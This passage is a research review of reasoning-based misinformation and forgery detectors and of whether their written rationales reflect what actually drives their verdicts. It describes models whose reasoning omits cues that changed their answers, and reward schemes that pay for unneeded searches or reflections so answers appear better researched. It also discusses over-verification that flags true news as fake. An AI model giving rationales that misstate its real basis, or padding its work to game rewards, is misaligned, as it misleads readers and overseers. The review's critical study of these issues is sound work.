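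| Detector, on the validation items | Accuracy | Fake-class F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "fake" | 70.0% | 82.4 | 41.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B with MMD-Agent | 71.4% | 82.5 | 51.8 |
| REFORM | 64.7% | 74.9 | 57.6 |

REFORM still has the highest macro-F1 of the three, but its lead over LLaVA shrinks from 23 points to about 6. Its fake-class F1 is lower than that of a detector that ignores the items. REFORM correctly labels about 40% of the real items, whereas LLaVA correctly labels only about 13% and gets its high accuracy by labelling nearly everything fake.

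On the test items, REFORM's macro-F1 is about 56.8, roughly the same as Liu and colleagues found for VILA-13B with MMD-Agent and well below their results for LLaVA-1.6-34B and GPT-4V. REFORM's developers left all three models out of their comparison. REFORM has only 376 million parameters, so matching a 13-billion-parameter model is still a respectable result, particularly on a benchmark that includes false claims as well as manipulated pictures.

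### Veritas: explaining afterwards helps almost as much

REFORM's result would mean less if it depended on an unusual architecture. Veritas, an ordinary VLM trained to detect fake faces, offers an indirect check, since it works on face images without any news text. In *VERITAS*, Tan, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained the model on three kinds of forgery and tested it at four levels of difficulty. The easiest level uses familiar sources. The others introduce new image generators, new kinds of forgery (such as changed lighting) and new sources of images, including fakes from social media.

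They compared four kinds of output a model might learn to write: the verdict alone, the verdict followed by an explanation, free-form reasoning followed by the verdict, and reasoning in a set pattern followed by the verdict. The figures are accuracies.

| What the model writes | Familiar | New generators | New forgeries | New sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 97.8% | 93.3% | 73.0% | 69.5% |
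| Verdict, then explanation | 96.3% | 95.0% | 79.0% | 76.8% |
| Free reasoning, then verdict | 96.2% | 94.3% | 81.2% | 76.8% |
| Patterned reasoning, then verdict | 96.9% | 98.4% | 87.4% | 80.1% |

On the three unfamiliar tests, free reasoning raised mean accuracy by 5.5 points over giving the verdict alone. Giving the verdict first and then explaining it raised accuracy by 5.0 points, so nearly all of the gain from free reasoning came from training on rationales, as with REFORM. On familiar images, the verdict alone did best, which suggests that rationale training mainly stops the model from relying on quirks of the training set.

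In Tan and colleagues' results, the model that explained its verdict afterwards generalised much better than the one that gave only a verdict, although both verdicts depended only on the image. This fits poorly with their argument for reasoning first, which is that a verdict given before the explanation is prone to overfitting because it depends only on the image, like the verdict of a small vision model.

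Patterned reasoning did better still, scoring 4.5 points above free reasoning on the unfamiliar tests. Here the written text may be helping. The pattern can include a quick first judgement, a plan, detailed reasoning, a self-reflection and a conclusion, so the model might correct an early mistake before giving its verdict. But the training material also differed, and no model was trained to write the same patterned text after its verdict. Without that comparison, the extra points could come from better use of the text, better training, or both.

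The way the researchers made the training text is a reason not to take the self-reflections at face value. Three VLMs voted on which flaws each fake image had, and one of the three described them. A text-only model then rewrote the description as a sequence of thoughts. For real photographs of low quality, the instructions were to mention misleading flaws, such as blur, in the self-reflection. So the doubts in these examples come from a model rewriting a known answer as if it were still working it out.

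The rewards then encourage more planning and self-reflection. A correct verdict earns 2 points if the response includes either and 1 point if it doesn't, while a wrong verdict after self-reflection loses 1 point. A model that is already confident therefore earns more by adding a reflection, whether or not it needs one. A second reward, for reflections that introduce a new perspective, discourages repetition but does not depend on whether the reflection affected the verdict.

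Tan and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning without the initial imitation step. The version that reasoned did worse than the answer-only version on familiar images but better on new generators and sources. Neither matched the models that had first imitated written examples.

### FactGuard and ThinkFake: no version trained on labels alone

Two other detectors are trained the same way. Their ablations remove a training step or a reward, but none compares the full model with one trained only to give the label, so we can't attribute their accuracy to reasoning. Their rewards do, however, affect how far a reader can trust the written reasoning.

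*FactGuard* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM to check news videos. The model first decides whether it needs more evidence. If so, it can search the web or look more closely at four frames from a chosen part of the video, and then it reasons again and gives its verdict. For a video titled "Toronto Bar Cheer at Kevin Durant's Injury", it searched for reports that Toronto fans had cheered the basketball player's injury, examined the seconds from 0:10 to 0:20, and answered "real". Unlike REFORM's rationales, this reasoning comes before the verdict and brings in new information, so it can influence the outcome.

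Li and colleagues' formula rewards the model whenever it uses a tool and reaches the right verdict, even if it would have been right without the tool. This is looser than their description, which says tool use is rewarded "only when it contributes to correct verification". A model that already recognises a fake can get extra reward by running a search it doesn't need, and its answer will then look better researched than it was.

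They also set separate penalties for calling a real video fake and for missing a fake one. Doubling the relative penalty for false alarms raised precision on one dataset from 82.2% to 83.2% but lowered recall from 80.6% to 75.0%. This can directly limit over-verification by making the model less ready to answer "fake", whatever its reasoning contains.

GPT-4o scored FactGuard's reasoning for "faithfulness", which here meant staying true to the video and its transcript. Li and colleagues included only items with a correct verdict, and the prompt told GPT-4o that the verdict was correct. This keeps wrong verdicts from lowering the reasoning scores, but it also excludes convincing rationales for wrong verdicts, which would be the most likely to mislead a reader.

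Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkFake*, trained a vision-language model to recognise AI-generated images, again without news text. They first trained it to imitate 638 rationales from a teacher model that had been given the label, then used GRPO to train it on 5,000 labelled images. Its responses follow a fixed structure that includes a step called "Auxiliary Tool Inspection" and ends with a judgement.

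In that step the model gives the assessments of three experts, one for the content of the scene, one for low-level traces and one for both. During training, three existing detectors supply the target values, and the model earns a reward for coming close to them. As Huang and colleagues describe the method, the finished model predicts these detectors' outputs without running them. Someone reading about a low-level inspection could easily assume, mistakenly, that a forensic tool had examined the image. The figure is the VLM's own estimate, though it may well be useful for the verdict.

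### PCGR: a verdict calculated from named concepts

A detector can also build its explanation into the calculation instead of writing free text. PCGR, the detector in *Probabilistic Concept Graph Reasoning for Multimodal Misinformation Detection* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), uses a set of questions, called concepts, such as "Does the text exaggerate the event?" During training, GPT-5 proposes concepts by examining items that PCGR gets badly wrong. Filters remove concepts that duplicate earlier ones or apply to almost all items or almost none. PCGR then estimates a probability for each concept and combines the probabilities through a layered graph.

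In one example, the caption refers to a video but the picture is a photograph. PCGR gives the concept "right context" a probability of only 0.08. That value passes up through the graph and contributes to a final score of 0.21, which here means "fake".

So the concepts do enter into the verdict, but they are not all that does. The published formula for a node $i$ with parent concepts $\text{Pa}(i)$ is

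$$\hat p_i = \lambda p_i \cdot (1-\lambda)\prod_{j \in \text{Pa}(i)} \alpha_{ij}\,p_j, \qquad \hat y = \hat p_0$$

Here $p_i$ is the node's own score, $\lambda$ sets the balance between that score and the parents' scores, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 over the parents. The final score $\hat y$ therefore includes $p_0$, the top node's own score, which PCGR computes from the picture and caption. This means that information from the picture and caption can affect the verdict without going through the named concepts.

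How much of the score bypasses the concepts depends on the formula, which probably contains a misprint. If $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the formula as printed can never give a score above 0.25, and the example's 0.21 would be very hard to reach with such low values coming up the graph. A plus sign between the two terms would make more sense, but then the concepts could contribute only very little at a node with several parents. With three parents, the product of the weights is at most $1/27$, so nearly all of the score would come from $p_0$. The released code may work differently. In the ablation, removing the automatic growth of concepts lowered micro-F1 by about 12.9% on AMG, a dataset with detailed labels for types of fake news, which suggests that the concepts matter in practice.

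PCGR's concepts also may not mean what their names suggest. Where a dataset has labels for types of manipulation, PCGR uses them to train the matching concepts. The other concepts have no labels and are trained mainly on whether the final verdict was right. The node for exaggeration may therefore respond to anything that helps separate real from fake, such as a topic common among the fakes. Researchers could check this by having people mark which captions exaggerate and comparing their answers with the node's probabilities.

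Even so, PCGR allows a test that REFORM's rationales do not. A researcher can change the probability of one concept alone and recalculate the verdict. Editing a sentence in a REFORM rationale would not change the verdict.

Yang and colleagues compare PCGR with GPT-5, among other models. The table gives accuracy and F1.

| Dataset | GPT-5 | PCGR |
|---|---|---|
| MiRAGeNews | 56.8% / 54.0 | 80.2% / 70.9 |
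| MMFakeBench | 58.8% / 57.2 | 80.6% / 73.5 |
| AMG | 59.9% / 57.9 | 84.3% / 79.8 |

PCGR was trained on items from each dataset, while GPT-5 was given no examples, so the gap of more than 20 points combines the effects of the concept graph and the training. MGCA, a trained detector without such a graph, reached 72.3%, 74.1% and 78.2%, 6 to 8 points below PCGR. GPT-5 scored 58.8% on MMFakeBench, lower than the 70% that always answering "fake" would score on the full benchmark. The comparison does not include GPT-5 with different amounts of step-by-step reasoning, so its weak results are little evidence of whether such reasoning helps.

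## Which steps of a rationale support its verdict

PCGR lets a researcher change one named concept and recalculate the verdict. With a free-text rationale, the nearest equivalent is to delete one step and see how much less likely the verdict becomes. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* does this for misinformation detection and uses the results to choose training data for LonsRex, a set of small detectors. The study uses claims without pictures and language models rather than VLMs.

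### Deleting one step at a time

Take a claim $x$, a verdict $\hat y$ and a rationale $E$ made of verification steps $e_1, \dots, e_L$. The contribution of step $e_l$ is the log-probability of the verdict given the full rationale, minus its log-probability when that step is missing:

$$\Delta_l = \log P(\hat y \mid x, E) - \log P(\hat y \mid x, E \setminus \{e_l\})$$

Suppose a model reads a three-step rationale about a claim that the bridge at Hollen collapsed on Monday, then gives the verdict "fake" a probability of 90%.

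| Deleted step | Probability of "fake" without it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "The council demolished this bridge two years ago." | 60% | ln(0.90/0.60) = 0.41 |
| "The claim doesn't name a reporter." | 90% | 0 |
| "Storms do sometimes bring down bridges." | 95% | ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.05 |

The first step supports the verdict, the second has no effect on it, and the third counts against it. A step can count against the verdict without being a fault. The third step is true, and a careful checker might well mention it before concluding that the claim is fake.

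A contribution of zero can be misleading too. If the rationale also contained "The council's website lists the bridge as demolished", deleting either of the two sentences about the demolition would leave the other in place. Each would therefore score near zero, even though deleting both might change the verdict.

The researchers applied the formula to rationales written by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. In rationales with a correct verdict, 42.85% of the steps had a negative contribution, and most contributions were close to zero. They conclude that even correct rationales contain many useless or harmful steps. The data fit "useless" better than "harmful", because about half the contributions would be negative if deleting a step only changed the probability slightly and at random. The share of negative steps was also almost the same in rationales with a wrong verdict (41.55%), so the sign of a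 tiny contribution probably carries little information.

They then asked how few steps would do. They ranked the steps by contribution and looked for the smallest number $\kappa$ of top steps that satisfied

$$\log P(\hat y \mid x, E_{\text{top-}\kappa}) \ge (1-\epsilon)\log P(\hat y \mid x, E), \qquad \epsilon = 0.01$$

Two steps were enough in only about 2.8% of correct rationales, and four were enough in about 12.9%. The researchers point out that people often need just one or two key facts to see that a claim is false.

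The test is very strict, however. Log-probabilities are negative, so multiplying one by 0.99 makes the requirement harder to meet. If the full rationale gives the verdict 90%, the selected steps must give it at least 90.09%, so even the complete rationale would fail. The researchers may have meant to allow 1% of slack in the other direction, but that would lower the threshold only to 89.9%. Two steps that gave the verdict 89% would count as insufficient either way. The low percentages therefore don't show that most rationales lack a few steps that provide most of the support for the verdict.

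### The scoring model did not write the rationale

The probabilities in these calculations came from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model than the two that wrote the rationales. The contributions therefore measure how far each step moves Qwen3-4B towards the verdict, not how much it influenced the model that wrote it. For example, Qwen3-235B might have recognised a well-known hoax before writing its rationale, and then included a step about a demolished bridge that affected Qwen3-4B's probability but not its own verdict.

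This arrangement is sensible for choosing training data, since Qwen3-4B is one of the models that will learn from the text, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

Work on general reasoning, mostly mathematics, gives some idea of how much the difference matters. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B continue 50 times from each point in its own reasoning and counted how often it reached its original answer. Only about 1.8% of steps clearly changed that rate by more than 10 percentage points. In one solution by a reasoning model, two steps began with a possible error in the set-up. One had no effect, and the other raised the rate from about 52% to 94%. Other models that read the text were poor at picking out the steps that mattered, especially in correct solutions. Du and colleagues also warn that a stretch of reasoning may not have the same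 value for another model.

A step's position in the rationale may also affect how much it supports the verdict. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's answer often settles abruptly, well before its reasoning ends, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. A late step could still influence the verdict of a second model reading it for the first time.

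In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) deleted steps from mathematical reasoning and tested the model that wrote it on the remaining steps. Gemini-2.5-Pro, reading the text, identified the removable steps with at most 60% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. But classifiers trained on one model's internal activations predicted fairly well which steps mattered to another model. Qwen3-4B's probabilities may therefore be a better guide to which steps matter to a larger model than Qwen3-4B's stated opinion, at least in mathematics. Nobody has shown this for rationales about news.

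### Longer answers and more false alarms

The same study compares a direct prompt with a CoT prompt on four sets of claims. GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++ come from *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023), but the study leaves out their machine-written items. MultiDis and EUDisinfo contain only claims published after January 2024. The table gives accuracy without and with CoT.

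| Detector | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ | MultiDis | EUDisinfo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "real" | 50.0% | 66.7% | 73.9% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.9 → 57.6% | 78.0 → 71.4% | 73.0 → 58.9% | 68.2 → 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.8 → 53.5% | 73.6 → 75.1% | 77.5 → 80.1% | 66.3 → 67.1% |

With CoT, Gemma2-2B, the third small model, went from 54.4% to 56.1% on GossipCop++. It scored 44.0%, 44.2% and 50.0% on the other three sets, far below a detector that always answers "real".

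CoT lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on every set, by 6.6 points on average, and lengthened its responses from 268 to 1,155 tokens per query. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 1.6 points, but its responses grew only from 85 tokens to 132. An extra 47 tokens can hold little reasoning, so the gain is weak evidence that reasoning improves accuracy.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how many errors of each kind Qwen3-4B made, but we can calculate this from the published accuracy and F1 and the number of real and fake items in each set. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of the share of fake items and the share of real items classified correctly, so always giving the same answer scores 50%.

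| Qwen3-4B, without and with CoT | Fakes caught | True items called fake | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop++ | 52 → 84% | 34 → 69% | 59 → 58% |
| PolitiFact++ | 66 → 92% | 16 → 39% | 75 → 77% |
| MultiDis | 40 → 99% | 15 → 55% | 62 → 72% |
| EUDisinfo | 42 → 95% | 19 → 52% | 62 → 72% |

With CoT, Qwen3-4B became much more likely to answer "fake". On GossipCop++, little else changed. On MultiDis and EUDisinfo, it also became better at telling the two classes apart, since the share of fakes it caught rose by more than the share of true items it flagged as fake. Its accuracy still fell on both sets, by 14 points on MultiDis, because it needed too little evidence to answer "fake" and true items outnumber fakes.

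CoT can also make a model less likely to label items fake. On MultiDis, it lowered the share of true items that Llama-3.1-70B labeled fake from 41% to 5%, but also lowered the share of fake items the model detected from 78% to 58%. The model's mean accuracy across the four datasets rose from 66.2% to 77.7%, an unusually large gain. Of the nine larger models in the study, six did worse with CoT on an average of accuracy and F1, and three did better.

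### Over-verification

gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, was far too ready to answer "fake". On PolitiFact++ its scores with CoT imply that it caught about 86% of the fakes but also called about 57% of the true items fake. Its accuracy was 57.1%, nearly 10 points below always answering "real". Without the CoT prompt it scored 57.5%, as one might expect of a model that reasons in either case.

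The researchers call this over-verification. Reasoning models write more verification steps, and if any one step turns up something suspicious, the verdict tends to be "fake". Their example is a genuine article about coral bleaching. gpt-oss-120b accepted most of it but flagged a loss figure of 99.7% as extreme, the phrase "very very severe" as too informal, and one sentence as an odd mix of topics. It answered "likely fake". A reasoning version of Qwen3-4B spent 5,363 tokens on the article, and its reasoning also ended in doubt because of the 99.7% figure. Llama-3.1-70B used 534 tokens and answered "real".

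A little arithmetic shows how quickly such doubts add up. If each check wrongly flags a true item with probability $a$, the checks are independent, and one flag is enough for "fake", then $n$ checks produce a false alarm with probability

$$1-(1-a)^n$$

When $a$ is 5%, four checks wrongly flag 18.5% of true items and twelve flag 46%. More checks also catch more fakes. The table below assumes that each check flags a fake item 30% of the time.

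| Rule for answering "fake" | True items called fake | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Four checks, one flag suffices | 18.5% | 76% |
| Twelve checks, one flag suffices | 46% | 99% |
| Twelve checks, two flags needed | 12% | 91% |

Going from four checks to twelve under the one-flag rule mostly trades one kind of error for the other. Requiring a second flag gives better results than four checks on both counts. In this toy case the extra checks are useful, and the damage comes from letting a single doubt decide. (Checks by one model are unlikely to be independent, so real false alarms should grow more slowly than this.)

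gpt-oss-120b's results with another prompt fit that reading. PCoT asks a model to identify the persuasion techniques in a text before judging it. On MultiDis, switching from CoT to PCoT cut the share of true items that gpt-oss-120b called fake from 44% to 19%, and it caught slightly more of the fakes, 96% instead of 93%. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), on checking numerical claims, likewise describes models that over-analyse their way to a wrong conclusion, and notes that this can happen whatever the length of the reasoning.

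Not all reasoning models over-verify, contrary to the claim that they "always suffer" from it. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a reasoning model, and its PolitiFact++ scores with the direct prompt imply that it called fewer than 2% of true items fake while catching 69% of the fakes. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models were on average less inclined than others to believe a statement (59.3% against 71.0%), though the difference was not consistent across models. GPT-4o was strict with XFacta's real posts when it used multi-step reasoning, which looks like a milder case of over-verification.

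*Unequal Verdicts* (2026) cites evidence that when a language model's fact check wrongly calls a true statement false, people believe true news less. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested models for this error on GossipCop, using only text and no solved examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 called genuine entertainment stories fake more often than genuine hard news, by 10.1 and 8.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. In a sample of the errors, models treated claims about private life as unverifiable and therefore suspect. Telling DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker for entertainment news halved its false alarms with no detectable loss of recall, but barely helped GPT-5.2.

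Requiring a higher probability before a detector answers "fake" can correct a tendency to flag too many true items only if its false alarms are less confident than its correct detections. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on detectors of unsafe text and of unsupported answers, not on news. Reasoning generally raised accuracy. But with the threshold set so that a safety detector flagged at most 1% of harmless texts, it caught 40.0% of the unsafe ones without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. Reasoning had pushed the probabilities to the extremes, for wrong verdicts as well as right ones. In one case the probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. If fake-news detectors behave the same way, a stricter threshold will not clear many of the true items they flag.

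### What the selected rationales add in training

LonsRex is meant to train small models on reasoning without the surplus checks. Three Qwen3 models, the smallest with 32 billion parameters, each wrote one rationale for each of 316,000 fact-checked claims. About 598,000 of the 948,000 rationales passed basic filters, including a check for the right verdict. LonsRex scored these by how much their steps contributed and kept 200,000. The table gives mean accuracy over the four test sets, on which always answering "real" would score 64.4%.

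| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None, direct prompt | 69.5% | 67.3% |
| None, CoT prompt | 62.9% | 68.9% |
| 316,000 labels without rationales | 58.3% | 52.2% |
| All 598,000 rationales with the right verdict | 75.8% | 77.4% |
| 202,000 rationales from Qwen3-32B alone | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| 200,000 rationales selected by LonsRex | 83.1% | 81.8% |

The accuracy gain of about 22.97% reported in the abstract is the three small models' mean gain over CoT prompting, in points, on an average that mixes accuracy with F1. In accuracy alone, Qwen3-4B gained 13.6 points over the direct prompt, which is still a lot. A change in how readily the model answers "fake" doesn't fully explain the gain, since on MultiDis the trained Qwen3-4B caught 95% of the fakes and called 9% of the true items fake. It used 677 tokens per query, a little over half as many as with CoT prompting.

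The researchers describe LonsRex as comparable with DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 685 billion parameters. Their main comparison uses DeepSeek's chain-of-thought scores, which average 80.6%. With the direct prompt, DeepSeek reached 82.8%, almost the same as LonsRex's score.

It is harder to determine how much of the gain comes from rationales, because the label-only baseline is so poor. Qwen3-4B scored 78.0% on PolitiFact++ before any training, but 40.46% after training on the labels of 316,000 claims. Always answering "real" would score 66.7%. Something went wrong with this baseline, and the model may have learned quirks of the public collections that supplied the claims. If so, protection against such quirks would be a real benefit of rationales, as it seemed to be for Veritas. But the label-only version also trained on every claim, including any with a wrong label, while the LonsRex version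 saw only claims for which a larger model's verdict matched the label. Training on the labels of the selected claims alone would have separated the effect of rationales from the effect of selection. Without that separation, the 25-point gap between the two versions overstates what rationales add.

ThinknCheck, a text-only model with 1 billion parameters that checks claims against a document, has a similarly suspect baseline. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 78.1% when the model is trained to write a rationale first and 57.5% when it is trained to give only the label. On scientific claims, the label-only version scored 21.7%, so if it gave a verdict on every item, reversing all its answers would have scored 78.3%. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter checker that writes no rationale, reached 77.4% on the main test. A model can evidently learn that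 task well without writing reasons, though MiniCheck is larger and had different training data. Rao and colleagues also found that ThinknCheck did best with medium-length rationales. The longest rationales were associated with too much caution, which could be because hard claims lead to long rationales.

Comparing LonsRex's selected rationales with a similar number of unselected ones from Qwen3-32B gives a fairer estimate of what the selection adds, which is about 4 points for each of the two models in the table.

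Even those points may not come from finding the steps that matter. One part of the selection score multiplies a rationale's average contribution by $1 - s_{\text{suf}}$, where

$$s_{\text{suf}} = \log P(\hat y \mid x, E_{\text{top-3}}) - \log P(\hat y \mid x, E)$$

Suppose the full rationale gives its verdict a 90% probability. The multiplier is 1 if the three best steps alone also give 90%, but 1.69 if they give only 45%. The published formula therefore gives higher scores to rationales whose best steps are not sufficient, contrary to the method's stated aim. The other part of the score groups steps into perspectives, such as the reliability of the source, and adds up a value for each perspective in the rationale. In the published formula that value is never above zero, so covering another perspective can lower the total but never raise it. Unless the released code differs, LonsRex partly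 selects rationales that cover fewer perspectives. That alone might reduce over-verification. A comparison with the 200,000 shortest rationales would test this.

The choice of teacher mattered more than the selection. Qwen3-4B trained on gpt-oss-120b's correct rationales averaged only 66.2%. The researchers attribute this to noise from unnecessary steps and report that nearly half of gpt-oss-120b's rationales consisted almost entirely of steps with negative contributions. Keeping only rationales with correct verdicts may also be partly responsible. If gpt-oss-120b judges 86% of fakes correctly but only 43% of true items, as on PolitiFact++, filtering a balanced set of claims leaves two fakes for every true item. A student trained on that mixture could learn to favour "fake" regardless of what the rationales contain.

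A step's contribution to the verdict also does not depend on whether the step is true. LonsRex-4B correctly labelled the coral article "real". Its rationale looks thorough because it names a scientist, lists institutions and gives a verdict after each check, but it wrongly places the events in 2016–2017 and approves the article's statistics as accurate for those years. The article mentions 2017 as the date of an earlier record, and MultiDis contains nothing published before 2024. A false step like this can still make a model that reads it more likely to answer "real", and would then receive a positive score.

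## Cues that change a verdict but go unmentioned

Cue tests look for causes of a verdict that the rationale leaves out. Deleting steps from a rationale can show that a step had no effect on the verdict, but it can't reveal these missing causes. In a cue test, a researcher adds something to the input that should not affect the answer, sees whether the answer changes, and checks whether the rationale mentions the addition. In the invented Hollen bridge example, a rationale that discusses only the shadows leaves out the capitals that produced the verdict.

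Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using text-only models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin's team added cues to the prompt, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority figure or by putting the answer in the same position in every solved example. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but their written reasoning never mentioned it.

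The usual result of a cue test is a mention rate:

$$M = \frac{\text{changed answers whose rationale credits the cue}}{\text{all answers that changed towards the cue}}$$

Models don't always answer the same question the same way, so some answers change by chance. Suppose 20 answers in 100 change towards the cue, but 5 of them would have changed without it. A model that mentions the cue every time it causes a change would then have a mention rate of only 75%.

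### Hints in the question and hints in the picture

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) reports the closest tests on VLMs, though none of its tasks involved news. The main test used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. Each object is marked with a coloured box, and the model chooses between two options. The researchers tried three cues in the text and three rough counterparts in the image.

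| Type of cue | In the text | In the image |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "According to me, the answer is (A)" | A hint laid over the picture |
| Marking | Asterisks around one option | A thicker box around one object |
| Position | Which option comes first | Which object is on the left |

Every question had one version in which the cue pointed to the right answer and one in which it pointed to the wrong answer. If $a$ questions go from right to wrong when the cue becomes misleading, and $b$ go from wrong to right, the accuracy gap over $n$ questions is $(a-b)/n$. The researchers analysed the reasoning only where this gap was statistically significant, using

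$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

which has to exceed about 3.84. Four changes in the expected direction and none in the other would pass. Since they calculated mention rates only on the $a$ questions, a rate for one model and one cue could rest on as few as four answers.

The researchers tested twelve VLMs. Six were ordinary models from the Llama, Qwen and InternVL families. They class two others, LLaVA-CoT and VLM-R1, as having learned to reason by imitating written examples. The other four (QVQ, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini) learned through reinforcement learning. OpenAI releases only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, so a cue missing from the summary may still have been in the full reasoning.

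GPT-4.1 classified the reasoning by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned the cue but discarded it, or did not mention it. Only reasoning that relied on the cue counted as faithful, because the answers had all changed with the cue. For example, a model gives a false account if it writes "the hint says A, but I will ignore it" and then changes its answer to A.

The four models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned the cues much more often than the other models, which almost never mentioned them no matter how much the cues affected their answers. Written hints were mentioned most often, followed by weaker cues such as asterisks, and cues in the text were mentioned more often than equivalent cues in the image. Models almost never mentioned the thickness of a box or the left-right position of the objects. Giving the models 25 solved examples that followed the cue did not make them mention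 it more often.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also used two existing collections of photographs in which an irrelevant feature usually goes with the right answer. In Waterbirds, the model must tell water birds from land birds, and the background usually matches the bird. In CelebA, it must judge whether a celebrity is blond, and most of the blond people are women. The table shows the accuracy of five of the twelve models when the feature is helpful and when it is misleading.

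| Model | Waterbirds accuracy | Background credited | CelebA accuracy | Gender credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96% → 64% | 76% | 91% → 88% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2V-11B | 97% → 49% | 41% | 94% → 88% | 0% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95% → 36% | 94% | 94% → 87% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 96% → 85% | 87% | 93% → 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 90% | 70% | 92% → 87% | 0% |

The highest rate at which any of the twelve models mentioned gender was 1%. The researchers suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. A lake in the background is a sensible clue to what kind of bird is shown, but a person's gender is a poor reason to call their hair blond.

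The contrast is probably smaller than it looks in the table. Each photograph has only one version, so nobody can tell which answers the feature changed. Blond men may also be harder to classify for some other reason, such as shorter hair. And if gender changed only a few answers, we should expect few rationales to cite it.

If the suggestion is right, a VLM classifying news might readily mention that a caption cites no source, but not mention that the photograph was blurry or the caption was in capitals, even if those features determined the verdict.

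### Reasoning towards one answer and giving the other

Some of the rationales in the depth test contradicted themselves. In one, the model wrote that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door closer to the foreground, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer to the camera. Balasubramanian and colleagues call this "inconsistent" reasoning, in which the model reasons accurately towards the right answer and then abruptly gives the other one.

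Inconsistent reasoning was more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. A reader could therefore take it as a sign that something unmentioned has affected the verdict, as when a rationale finds nothing wrong with a news item but ends with "fake". But it was less common with the cues in the image, which also came up least often in the models' reasoning.

Training can remove this warning sign. If a detector relied on an irrelevant cue, a consistency reward like REFORM's would train it to write a rationale that fits the resulting verdict. The cue would still influence the verdict, but the rationale would no longer contradict it.

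### The outlet's name and the sound of a method

For news, an obvious cue is the publisher. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested how seven vision-language models judge the credibility of articles shown as images. The outlet's name, logo or web domain could override the evidence in the article, while a named author or the page layout did not. Changing only the name at the top of the page moved credibility across a range of about 11 in log-odds, equivalent to going from a probability of 0.4% to 99.6%. The shifts closely followed professional ratings of the outlets (correlation 0.88). In text-only tests, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models agreed less with statements about public health when the statements were attributed to Chinese sources.

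An outlet's track record is evidence, and human fact-checkers use it too, but anyone can paste an outlet's logo onto a picture. If a model bases its verdict on the logo and its rationale mentions only the lighting, the reader can't tell that the verdict depends on a cue that is easy to fake.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied a subtler cue, whether a source sounds scientific. They used text-only workplace message threads, not news. In one thread, four sources disagree about what share of its customers a company keeps, and the model has to give its own estimate. The researchers varied how an analyst presents a figure that conflicts with the others. They measured the analyst's influence as

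$$\text{SPI} = \frac{m - o}{s - o}$$

with $s$ for the analyst's figure, $o$ for the average of the other three and $m$ for the number the model gives. If the analyst's figure is 49%, the others average 82% and the model answers 54%, the index is 0.85, so the model has mostly sided with the analyst.

When the analyst was the only one who disagreed, a plausible description of the method with statistics raised the index by an average of about 0.45 across six models, compared with a bare claim. Jargon that didn't suit the task had little effect, so the models were not just responding to technical words. But it made little difference whether the numbers were possible. In one version, the analyst reports a 95% interval of 74.97–75.03% from 2,400 accounts, which is more than 50 times too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 caught this error every time when asked to review the claim in isolation, but in the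 threads its average index was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones.

In the four models that can run with thinking on or off, the plausible presentation raised the index in both modes. The increase was 0.53 with thinking and 0.48 without for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 0.24 and 0.11 for Qwen3-32B. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a slightly smaller effect with thinking on. The researchers also forced Qwen3-32B to start its response with the estimate, and traced which words in the thread affected the number. The description of the method affected it before the model had written any reasoning. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the same mechanism operates once the model reasons at length.

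These models often credited the cue openly, calling the analyst's work the "most methodologically rigorous". A cue test would count that as faithful, although it is a bad reason to accept impossible numbers. Doubts in the reasoning were a weaker guide to the verdict. In a public health thread, Opus wrote that a correlation of 0.97 might reflect overfitting, then cited it as a strength. In the customer threads, Opus questioned the impossible interval in its reasoning in 15% of trials, and still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those. A fake post that describes an invented study might get the same treatment, but this experiment did not include one.

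### Tone, topic and single-modality shortcuts

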